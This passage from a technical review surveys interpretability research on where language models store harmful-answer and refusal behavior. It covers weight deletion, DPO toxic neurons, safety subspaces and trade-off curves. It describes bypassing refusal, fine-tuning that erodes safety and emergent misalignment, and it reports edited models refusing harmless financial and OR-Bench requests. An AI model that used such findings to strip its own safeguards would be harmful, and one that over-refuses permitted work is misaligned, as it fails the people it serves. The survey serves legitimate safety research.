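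Among the Qwen chat models, harmful answers were easier to separate from other abilities in larger versions. The researchers couldn't separate them in the version with 1.5 billion weights. They could at 7 billion, but the model lost considerable general ability. The 14- and 32-billion versions gave the cleanest results. A larger model has more room to represent different properties separately, which might explain the trend. The trend comes from only one family of models, so it is hard to say whether it would continue in much larger systems.

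### Writing harmful answers and explaining harm

Neurologists who infer functions from brain injuries distinguish between single and double dissociations. If an injury leaves one patient able to understand speech but unable to speak, that is a single dissociation. It doesn't establish that speaking and understanding depend on separate parts of the brain, because speaking may be harder and suffer first from any damage. If another patient can speak but not understand, the two cases together form a double dissociation, which difficulty alone can't explain.

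Orgad and colleagues found a double dissociation between writing harmful answers and refusing. Deleting the first set of weights left refusal intact, and models that had lost refusal could still write harmful answers. The researchers also looked for a dissociation between writing harmful answers and understanding harm. They asked the edited models to explain why a request was harmful, and to say whether various requests were harmful at all:

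| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognized | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Refusals when asked to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Refusals when asked to classify | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

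The researchers tried to bypass refusal for the first four measures but not for the last two. The edited models could still explain harm fairly well, though in Llama the deletion caused many false alarms. In ordinary use, however, people would rarely get these explanations, because both models refused almost every request for one. Without further changes, the edited Qwen model would be nearly useless to a company that wanted to help its moderators understand abuse.

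In the reverse experiment, the researchers deleted weights chosen for their role in explanations, and the results differed between the two models. In Qwen, explanation quality fell to 3.7 and the score for harmful answers rose from 0.17 to 0.51. This is roughly a double dissociation, but deleting the weights for harmful answers had already lowered explanation quality nearly as far, to 3.9, although the researchers measured the two slightly differently. Llama became largely incoherent both when it explained harm and when it wrote harmful answers, while its answers to trivia questions stayed coherent. Llama therefore shows only a single dissociation, which would also arise if writing a detailed harmful answer were harder than explaining harm.

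The researchers found weights in Qwen whose deletion stopped it from identifying harmful requests but left its explanations mostly intact. They found no such weights in Llama, where deletions reduced harm recognition, factual accuracy and coherence together.

The lists of weights for these abilities barely overlapped, with no two sharing more than 3.3 percent of their combined weights. Deleting the weights on one list could still affect another ability considerably, probably because weights in different places contribute to the same computation, just as genes far apart on a chromosome can affect the same trait. The small overlap is therefore not enough to establish that the lists have separate functions.

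### Refusing harmless financial questions

Standard tests rarely include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so Orgad and colleagues wrote a test using ordinary questions about money. They chose finance because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, but must answer many others.

The edited Llama model refused 70.1 percent of these harmless questions, up from 2.3 percent before the deletion. Its share of full-length answers fell from 86.4 to 12.1 percent. The Qwen models rarely refused, but they became apologetic. The smaller one had never apologized before the deletion and did so in 73.0 percent of its responses afterwards, usually before answering. The larger one apologized in 45.9 percent. The answers also became slightly less coherent.

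For a bank's customers, this side effect would matter far more than a small loss of accuracy on trivia. It also suggests that the deleted weights may support answers to anything close to what a model has learned to refuse, whether or not the answer would do harm. That could be another explanation for the transfer between types of harm, since safety training teaches models to refuse both malware and hate speech, even though the subjects have little in common. Orgad and colleagues partly agree, describing the mechanism as tightly coupled to content the model has learned to refuse.

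The side effect might be a case of vertical pleiotropy, in which changing one trait alters another. Deletion may make the model refuse more, which may stop it from giving financial advice that it could still write. The researchers tested this possibility for explanations by getting past refusal, and most of the apparent loss disappeared. The financial results include no such test, so Llama may have kept its ability to give financial advice, or the deletion may have damaged that ability directly. A developer could try to correct the excess refusals, but that wouldn't repair a damaged ability.

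### The weights that the method leaves out

The researchers' method excludes every weight on the list for harmless tasks, however much it contributes to harmful answers. For Llama, the list for harmful responses contained the 320,000 highest-ranked weights. If the share of weights deleted from Llama was within the reported range, no more than 80,000 of these remained after the exclusion, so at least three-quarters were also in the top 0.07 percent for harmless tasks. If the two lists were unrelated, they would have shared only about 220 weights.

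Some of this overlap arises because both scores multiply a weight by a gradient, so large weights tend to rank high for everything. Even so, the calculation suggests that most of the weights that matter for harmful answers also matter for harmless ones. The researchers deleted only the least pleiotropic part of the mechanism behind harmful answers. That part can be tiny even if the whole mechanism is large and mostly shared, so the figure of 0.0005 percent doesn't measure the mechanism's size.

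The exclusion also makes it more likely that general ability will drop only slightly, since the method protects the weights that harmless answers depend on most. The real finding is that the remaining weights affect harmful answers, which the exclusion doesn't guarantee. A small set of specific weights may be all an engineer needs, but a scientist who wants to know how models produce harmful answers would have to study the shared weights as well.

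Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how misleading a specific effect can be. They studied a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely, using the methods neuroscientists use to study brains. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, in some cases only Donkey Kong.

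Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that these last transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of addition, which Donkey Kong happened to need and the other two games did not. A fourth game might need the same operations, so calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. The procedure for finding them closely resembles the one for finding harm weights. An experimenter lists the parts that the target behavior needs and crosses off those that the comparison behaviors also need. The remaining parts will look specific, but only relative to the comparisons. For Llama, harmless financial questions were the equivalent of the fourth game.

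The comparison is limited because engineers designed the chip before anyone wrote Donkey Kong for it, whereas training shaped a language model's weights partly on the behaviors in question. The harm weights also mattered for new requests and for types of harm that the researchers hadn't used to choose them, and no one tested the Donkey Kong transistors in this way. An operation as general as addition would be unlikely to show this pattern. The deleted weights are probably related to sensitive requests as a group, although the name "harm weights" implies more than that.

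### Backups and counterweights

Disabling one transistor often stopped a game because the chip had few spare parts, but language models can partly compensate for lost components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Some late feed-forward layers that normally reduce the probability of the leading token also reduced it less. When the layer with the replaced output was in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70 percent of the lost signal.

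*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives a more detailed example from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence about Mary and John that ends "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads contribute most to this prediction, and the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one measures 2.57. Deleting the three heads changes this figure by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Deleting both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

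Simple arithmetic shows why a ranking can miss backups. Let a be the contribution of a main component and b the capacity of a backup that supplies only what the main one leaves undone. The strength of the behavior is then

y = a + b(1 − a)

With a = 1 and b = 0.9, y is 1. Deleting the main component lowers y to 0.9, deleting the backup changes nothing, and deleting both lowers y to 0. Scoring each component as Orgad and colleagues scored weights means multiplying its value by the rate at which y changes with it. The main component gets a × (1 − b) = 0.1, which makes it look minor, and the backup gets b × (1 − a) = 0, which makes it look irrelevant.

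Gong and colleagues prove that scoring components one at a time on an intact model can fail completely in such cases. They measured how much deleting each head mattered before and after removing the main heads, and ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the best ranking based on the intact model.

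Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something is missing. They studied how four models judge statements to be true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal. They varied this signal gradually. A setting of λ = 1 left it intact, 0 removed it and −1 reversed it. A later component's contribution to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

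E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is a fixed number. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the correct verdict. Once the main signal is removed, it contributes 1. An experimenter who compared only these two states might conclude that a backup had appeared, although the component followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. They chose the 81 components for their connection to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

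Both accounts imply that Orgad and colleagues could have missed part of the mechanism, because they ranked the weights on the intact model. A dormant backup would have a score near zero. A counterweight would make harmful answers less likely in the intact model, so its weights would tend to get positive scores, and the researchers deliberately kept weights with positive scores. After the deletion, the counterweight might make harmful answers more likely.

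The weights that support harmful answers appear to be somewhat redundant across layers. Orgad and colleagues deleted the chosen weights from one part of the network at a time and tested the models with refusal unavailable. In the smaller Qwen model, the score for harmful answers was still 0.70 after deletion in the first half of the layers and 0.63 after deletion in the second half. Deleting both brought it down to 0.13, so each half could apparently sustain the behavior without the other. No run of layers covering half of either Qwen model matched the effect of the full deletion. In Llama one such run did, but no run covering a quarter of the layers came close. The weights that support refusal, by contrast, had most of their effect within a few neighboring layers. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, called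 the set of harm weights "compact", but although the weights are few, they are spread across many layers.

Redundancy also makes it harder to interpret abilities that survive. If an edited model can still explain why a request is harmful, the deleted weights may have had no part in explanations, or other weights may have made up for their loss. Finding a side effect, such as the refusal of financial questions, is therefore more informative than not finding one. To look for hidden contributions, researchers could recalculate every score on the edited model and see which weights have become more important.

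Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they found are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. Their results don't support strict necessity, because models could still produce some harmful answers without these weights. After the deletion, Llama kept about half of its score on the hardest test. Retraining the edited models on harmful examples also partly restored the behavior, so much of the underlying knowledge had survived. But when a judge model rated how useful the responses would be to someone with bad intentions, the retrained models still scored lower than unedited models with the same retraining. Many of their responses had the layout of a harmful answer, with a title and numbered steps, but little usable content.

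## Before-and-after comparisons: what safety training changes

Besides running deletion experiments on a finished model, researchers can compare a model before and after safety training. Training changes nearly every weight slightly, so this is like comparing two strains that differ at millions of places in their DNA. Researchers still have to work out which differences matter.

### The toxic neurons of GPT-2

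Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, before and after DPO. They first trained a probe on online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe amounts to a direction w, and it rates a text as more toxic the further the text's vector lies along w. The probe classified 94 percent of new comments correctly.

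They then selected the 128 of the model's 98,304 neurons whose outgoing weights were closest in direction to w. One of these neurons made swear words, "garbage" and "trash" more likely. Subtracting that neuron's outgoing weights from the vector in the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208, but it barely changed the toxic neurons' weights, which had a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training. The neurons were less active because slight changes throughout the earlier layers added up to a shift in the vector that reached them, so it matched their incoming weights less closely. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass its ability to write toxic text, without removing that ability. In their account, the changes were spread over many layers but reduced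 toxicity by making a few neurons less active.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested whether quieting those neurons was enough. They trained four base models with DPO: GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they made a toxicity probe and selected the 256 neurons whose outgoing weights were most closely aligned with it.

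Next they gave each model 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic text and recorded every neuron's average activity after DPO. They then ran the original model with the selected neurons fixed at these averages, a technique called activation patching. Unlike deletion, which tests what a model can do without a component, patching tests how much of the trained model's behavior appears when only the chosen neurons act as they do after training. It also avoids the unnatural state that zeroing neurons can cause, which is why *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) used averages instead of zeros in a similar search.

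The share of DPO's effect that the neurons account for is

share = (toxicity before − toxicity with patching) / (toxicity before − toxicity after DPO)

For GPT-2, this is (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or about 24 percent. The starting score differs from Lee and colleagues' because Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All four groups patched |
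|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

Yang and colleagues also tried a narrower definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if the ten tokens it promoted most included a toxic one. Only 14 neurons in Mistral, seven in Llama and three in Gemma qualified, and they accounted for less than 2 percent of the effect in each model.

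The toxic neurons still have far more influence than typical neurons. In Llama, 256 neurons make up about 0.06 percent of the total but account for 3 percent of the effect.

### Small changes in many neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to toxicity:

contribution = activity × (out · w)

Here "out" is the neuron's list of outgoing weights and w is the probe direction, scaled to length one. DPO hardly changes the outgoing weights, so nearly all of the change in a neuron's contribution comes from its activity. The activity can be slightly negative, because the function g in these models gives small negative values when the arriving vector matches a neuron poorly. The neuron then adds a small multiple of its outgoing weights with their signs flipped.

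The neurons whose contributions fell during DPO therefore divide into four groups:

| Outgoing weights point | Activity before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toward toxicity | positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| toward toxicity | negative | falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| away from toxicity | positive | rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
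| away from toxicity | negative | rises toward zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

For example, if out · w is −0.5 and the neuron's activity rises from −0.10 to −0.06, its contribution falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons that point toward toxicity and have positive activity.

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. It could reduce toxicity more than DPO because it left out the neurons that had changed in a direction that increased toxicity, which made up between 42 and 48 percent of neurons in each model. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, GPT-2's toxicity rose to 0.853.

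Some of these opposing changes may have protected ordinary text. To test general quality, the researchers had the models continue Wikipedia sentences and scored how many words matched the originals. Patching the four groups lowered these scores by 5 to 12 percent, while DPO left them almost unchanged. But DPO hurt the model's ability to predict ordinary text more than patching did, and patching hurt it only a little. So it is unclear which method had the smaller side effects.

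The four groups probably don't represent four separate mechanisms. Yang and colleagues put a neuron in a group only if its contribution to toxicity had fallen, so the groups were bound to reduce toxicity together if the calculation was roughly right. They also found practically no correlation between the change in a neuron's activity and how closely its outgoing weights matched the probe. If activity had changed at random, about half of the neurons would still have reduced toxicity, and in Llama those neurons would have split into four nearly equal groups, as they did. The evidence better supports the conclusion that DPO's effect is the small net result of very many opposing changes.

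In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing neurons without looking at the trained model. They took the 55 percent of neurons most closely aligned with the probe and changed the activity of each by 1 percent in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the word-overlap scores fell again. Tiny changes to most of the network's neurons can therefore be enough to suppress toxicity, but this doesn't show that DPO works the same way.

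The percentages also depend on what else the researchers have patched. In Llama, they added the four groups one at a time, and toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.488, 0.465, 0.391 and 0.278. The first group contained about 61,000 neurons but reduced toxicity no more than the 256 toxic neurons had. The last group, of similar size, reduced it by 0.113. The models always wrote the most probable token, so small changes in activity may have had no visible effect until they added up to change a word. The 3 percent figure for Llama therefore measures the effect of patching the toxic neurons alone, and they might contribute more alongside other changes. Researchers could test this by returning only those neurons to their old activity in the trained model.

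Describing toxicity with one direction is another simplification. Yang and colleagues also tried three directions in GPT-2, roughly corresponding to swearing, milder insults and sexual language. About three-quarters of the neurons pointed toward at least one of these and away from another. Making such a neuron less active would reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another, which resembles antagonistic pleiotropy.

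### Neurons that safety and helpfulness share

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied three models with about 7 billion weights each. They chose neurons by how much their activity changed during DPO, regardless of which words the neurons promoted. Patching the 20,000 neurons whose activity changed most, 3 to 6 percent of the total, recovered over 90 percent of the safety that DPO had added. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

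This is compatible with what Yang and colleagues found, because 20,000 neurons is nearly 80 times as many as 256. It also helps explain why the toxic neurons account for so little. The safety neurons that Chen and colleagues examined most closely promoted tokens unrelated to safety, such as words about food, conjunctions and closing brackets, so a search for neurons linked to toxic vocabulary would have missed them.

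Many of the same neurons also changed when Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful. To test whether these shared neurons affected behavior, they copied the neurons' activity from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one. The safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe in all three model families. Copying in the other direction made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. Both kinds of training relied on the same neurons but required different levels of activity from them.

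Their training method affected where they could find these changes, though. To keep each neuron's weights the same, they used a form of fine-tuning that only rescales the activity of neurons in the feed-forward networks, whereas ordinary DPO can also change the attention layers.

### Where training made changes and what a behavior depends on

It is easy to assume that if safety training changed certain weights, the harmful behavior must be located there. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 are a counterexample. Suppose that a model's toxicity is

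y = a × b

where a is the activity of a toxic neuron and b is the strength of its outgoing weights. Before training, a and b are both 1, so y is 1. Training changes earlier layers and lowers a to 0.2, but leaves b alone, so y falls to 0.2. A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole improvement to a. A deletion experiment finds that setting b to zero eliminates toxicity in both models. Toxic text depends on b even though training never changed it.

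Both experiments identify weights that affect behavior, but one compares a weight's present value with its value before training, and the other compares it with zero. A weight may also change during training without affecting the behavior under study.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples that normally cause broad misbehavior. Removing a set of directions from the model's activity prevented the broad misbehavior. Preventing the weights from changing along those same directions left the rate of misaligned responses practically unchanged, at 26.6 percent compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. The two tests trained different sets of matrices, so they are not exactly comparable. But the result makes sense if existing weights could already produce activity along those directions, because a change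 elsewhere could then make them do so more often.

Freezing the weights that safety training changed most may not preserve a model's safety, because later training could still undo it by changing other weights that influence the same activity.

### The search for a safety subspace

Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task, such as mathematics, can weaken its refusals even if the new examples are harmless. Some proposed defenses assume that safety training moves the weights in a distinctive set of directions, called a safety subspace. If so, engineers could keep only the later weight changes that leave safety intact. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

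For each matrix of weights, they subtracted the base model's values from those of the safety-trained model. A standard method, singular value decomposition, then expressed the difference as a sum of simple pieces:

W(trained) − W(base) = Σ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece responds to an input pattern vᵢ and changes the output along uᵢ, and sᵢ is the size of the change. The researchers took the k largest pieces and treated their output directions as the candidate safety subspace. If D is the change from later fine-tuning, they could split it into two parts:

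part inside the subspace = PD, where P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₖuₖᵀ

part outside the subspace = D − PD

For example, if the subspace contains only the direction (1, 0), a change of (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) inside and (0, 4) outside.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change inside the candidate subspace. As controls, they kept the same number of directions chosen at random. They measured accuracy on school mathematics problems and scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The candidate subspace held no more of the change than a random one did, but the part it held preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness. They inferred that any training has strong effects in these directions.

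Their tables are still compatible with a weaker link to safety. In Llama 2, with half of the directions kept, the candidate subspace preserved 52 percent of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21 to 25 percent for the random controls. For mathematics, the figures were 60 percent for the candidate subspace and 50 percent for the controls. The two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern less clearly. The subspace may therefore preserve harmful changes somewhat better than other changes, though it is far from specific to them.

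A defense would need to remove harmful changes and leave useful ones, so the researchers also tested removal. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the change inside the candidate subspace. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell. Removing the candidate directions reduced mathematical ability faster than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so the supposed safety subspace was a worse choice for this purpose than random directions.

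In the three Qwen models, the mixture raised the harmfulness score by only 0.5 to 0.7 points, so a modest selective effect would have been hard to see. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations, though. In two Qwen models, filtering the changes did not lower scores on a test of general knowledge or make the models refuse many more harmless requests. The researchers also could not separate safety from mathematics by filtering one layer at a time, or when they repeated the tests on a small Llama model that they had trained for safety with DPO.

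### Do harmful and useful training use the same directions?

The largest pieces of the safety-training change might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different kinds of training. If a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … are perpendicular directions of length one that span subspaces A and B, the overlap is

overlap = Σ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / (number of directions in the smaller subspace)

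The sum covers every pair. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 400/4,096, or 0.1.

All the changes overlapped more than chance would predict. The strongest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics, except in models the researchers trained for safety themselves, where it was between safety training and mathematics. If there were a distinct safety subspace, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap especially strongly, because both should use it.

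Part of the overlap between harmful and mathematical fine-tuning could arise because both started from the same model and used the same settings. The measure also squares every similarity, so it can't distinguish changes in the same direction from changes in opposite directions. Two kinds of training could therefore overlap completely by this measure and have opposite effects on safety.

The overlap measure is insensitive to small differences. Suppose two subspaces have 400 directions each, and only one direction is specific to safety. Sharing that direction adds only 1/400, or 0.0025, to the overlap, even if the direction has a large effect on refusal.

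This helps explain a similar result for activity. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts produced activity in broadly overlapping subspaces, and that two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with the mathematical prompts. They accept that other researchers have turned refusal on and off with a single direction, but argue that a direction can work in one model without belonging to a stable subspace that contains only safety.

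Later work supports their doubts about filtering. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a similar filter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that simply shrinking the fine-tuning changes by the same amount restored refusal just as well. The filter apparently helped by making the changes smaller, and the choice of directions added little. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reported that fine-tuning can undermine safety along many unrelated directions, so blocking a few of them would not be enough.

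Other defenses define the subspace differently. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) records a model's activity on harmful prompts and restricts fine-tuning to changes that leave the outputs on those prompts nearly unchanged. If x is an activity vector from a harmful prompt and D is the change to a weight matrix, Dx must be approximately zero. This method doesn't assume that safety training changed the weights in a distinctive way. But if harmless prompts produce similar activity, the restriction will also limit what the model can learn about them.

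### How the subspace and deletion results can both be true

Ponkshe and colleagues could not separate harmful behavior from useful learning, whereas Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers by deleting a tiny share of the weights. Orgad and colleagues cite Ponkshe and colleagues' subspace result but do not test whether it conflicts with their own. The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the disagreement.

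A mechanism could involve very few weights without fitting into a small subspace, because the number of nonzero weights in a matrix doesn't determine how many directions its outputs cover. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ones along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has only 4,096 nonzero weights, but its outputs cover all 4,096 directions. If every entry is one, the matrix has almost 17 million nonzero weights, but its outputs all lie along a single direction.

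Orgad and colleagues deleted an average of roughly 180 to 360 harm weights per matrix from Llama. If those weights are in different rows, deleting them could change the output along hundreds of directions. Filtering by subspace alters nearly every entry of a matrix at once, so it is poorly suited to isolating a few hundred scattered weights, and its failure does not mean that such weights don't exist.

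The studies also selected their targets differently. Orgad and colleagues excluded the weights that mattered most for harmless tasks, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues targeted the largest changes from safety training without excluding any. Large changes are likely to affect many abilities, so their effect on mathematics isn't surprising. Most of the highest-ranked harm weights in Llama also ranked highly for harmless tasks, so both studies indicate that much of what supports harmful behavior also supports other abilities. Orgad and colleagues found that the remainder was large enough to matter.

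The two studies also measured harmfulness differently. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models harmful requests directly, so a higher score might only mean that fine-tuning had weakened refusal. Orgad and colleagues also tested models that could not refuse. Changing a model's willingness to answer may require broad changes that have little to do with the weights that produce the answer.

Finally, the models differed in size and training. Among Qwen models, Orgad and colleagues got a clean separation only in versions larger than those that Ponkshe and colleagues studied, so the two studies broadly agree on the smaller versions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because deletion worked well on an OLMo model with only 7 billion weights after DPO. The amount of safety training may also matter. The models that Ponkshe and colleagues themselves trained for safety remained quite harmful. For example,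 the training lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54.

Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from Llama by deleting weights selected by two different methods, one of which deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. The two sets had almost no weights in common, yet deleting either made the model stop refusing most harmful requests. So when one method locates a behavior in a set of weights, there is little reason to expect another method to find the same set.

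### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

Researchers could run both methods on the same model, using the same tests. Qwen2.5-14B would be a good choice, because deletion worked well on it and both its base and chat versions are public. The tests should include mathematics, general knowledge and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and should measure harmful answers when the model cannot refuse.

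They would first repeat the subspace experiment on this larger model. If filtering now reduced harmfulness with little loss of mathematical ability, model size would explain much of the disagreement. If filtering still failed while deletion succeeded, they could build a new subspace that excludes the directions most important for useful tasks. If that worked, it would suggest that the original subspace was too broad. If the new subspace also failed, the harm weights would probably be too scattered for a small set of directions to capture.

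Researchers could also fine-tune the model on the mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then compare undoing the changes only at the harm weights with undoing changes of the same total size at other weights. If the first reversal reduced harmfulness much more than the second, without a much larger loss of mathematical ability, the weights that support harmful answers would also be where fine-tuning has its harmful effect. If both reversals gave the same result, the harm weights could still be necessary for the behavior without being where fine-tuning restores it.

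The OLMo models would allow a more direct test of what safety training does, because their developers have published the weights from each stage of training. Orgad and colleagues suspect that DPO concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights. Researchers could measure how much DPO changed the harm weights, compared with other weights of similar size in the same matrices. Even if DPO changed the harm weights no more than the others, it might have made the model depend on them more by changing the activations that reach them.

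## Trade-off measurements: what else changes when a behavior is edited

Engineers can make almost any edit stronger or weaker by changing how many weights they delete, what multiple of a direction they add or how long they train. Stronger edits tend to change other behaviors along with the target, so a result at one strength is weak evidence of how separable a behavior is.

### Trade-off curves

A trade-off curve plots the loss of some other ability against the reduction in the target behavior as the strength of an edit varies. If the loss stays near zero until the reduction is large, the behavior is highly separable from that ability. To compare two edits fairly, researchers compare the losses at the same reduction in the target behavior.

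In this invented example, the original model gives harmful answers to 60 percent of test requests and solves 80 percent of mathematics problems:

| Harmful answers remaining | Mathematics with edit A | Mathematics with edit B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no edit) | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 79% | 78% |
| 40% | 78% | 76% |
| 20% | 60% | 73% |
| 10% | 35% | 70% |

Suppose the developers of edit A publish only their result at a harmful-answer rate of 40 percent, and the developers of edit B publish only theirs at 20 percent. Edit A seems less damaging because it lowers the mathematics score by two points, while B lowers it by seven. A also removes ten percentage points of harmful answers for each point of mathematics lost, compared with fewer than six for B. But a company that needs to reach 20 percent would lose 20 points of mathematics with A and only seven with B. The curves cross, so the better edit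 depends on how large a reduction the company needs.

### Changing fewer neurons

Real comparisons are also harder to interpret when the edits differ in strength. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to change the personality of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance by making it more or less extraverted, without harming its other abilities. An earlier method, NPTI, changes the activity of roughly 20,000 neurons to move a trait in one direction. The unedited model solved 75.4 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. NPTI lowered this score by an average of 16 points when it strengthened a trait and 41 points when it weakened one.

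To find a smaller target, Zheng and colleagues recorded neuron activity on 1,000 pairs of texts, one high and one low in the trait. They kept neurons whose average activity differed between the two kinds of text by more than 0.8 standard deviations and whose difference was among the largest 0.5 percent. In one layer, 21 to 41 percent of neurons met the first condition, depending on the trait, so mere association with a personality trait is very common. Together the two conditions left about 1,400 neurons across 20 layers. Editing these neurons lowered GSM8K scores by ten points when the edit strengthened a trait and by five when it weakened one.

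Part of this advantage may come from a weaker edit. Zheng and colleagues tested mathematics at a strength of 0.8, where their sweep gave an average trait score of 8.02 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for NPTI. They reported 9.11 for the new method in their main comparison, but the sweep reached only 8.59 even at a strength of 1.0. A fair comparison would test mathematics at strengths where both methods change the trait equally.

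The smaller edit also did not reduce the drop in scores on TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test. It lowered scores by 6.2 points when strengthening traits and 8.2 when weakening them, compared with 5.1 and 6.5 for NPTI. The selection method compared only the two ends of each trait, so it could select neurons that other abilities also depend on. Zheng and colleagues suggest excluding neurons that correlate strongly with reasoning, much as Orgad and colleagues protected the weights that mattered most for harmless tasks.

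### Harmless requests outside the test

Limiting side effects on one test does not ensure they stay small on another. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made models refuse more by zeroing rows of their weight matrices. Each row holds the weights that produce one number in a matrix's output. They looked for rows that favored compliant opening words, such as "Sure", over refusing ones, such as "Unfortunately". A row scored higher if it did this more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, and lower if it mattered for predicting ordinary text.

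For each type of harm, they tried 36 combinations of the penalty and the number of rows. They chose the one that made the model refuse the most harmful prompts while refusing no more than 10 percent of the matched harmless prompts and still predicting ordinary text reasonably well.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chosen edits raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests to between 82 and 95 percent, while the model refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless prompts. For one of the scoring methods, the researchers also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, and the model refused only about 27 percent of the harmful requests. The effect therefore depended on which rows were zeroed, not only on how many were zeroed in each layer.

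On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. The 10 percent limit had protected only the kind of harmless prompt that the researchers used to enforce it. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems also fell by 22 to 34 points. Refusal of medical and legal requests was even harder to add. It required zeroing up to about a tenth of all rows, which reduced mathematical accuracy to almost nothing.

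### Steering one safety behavior and measuring others

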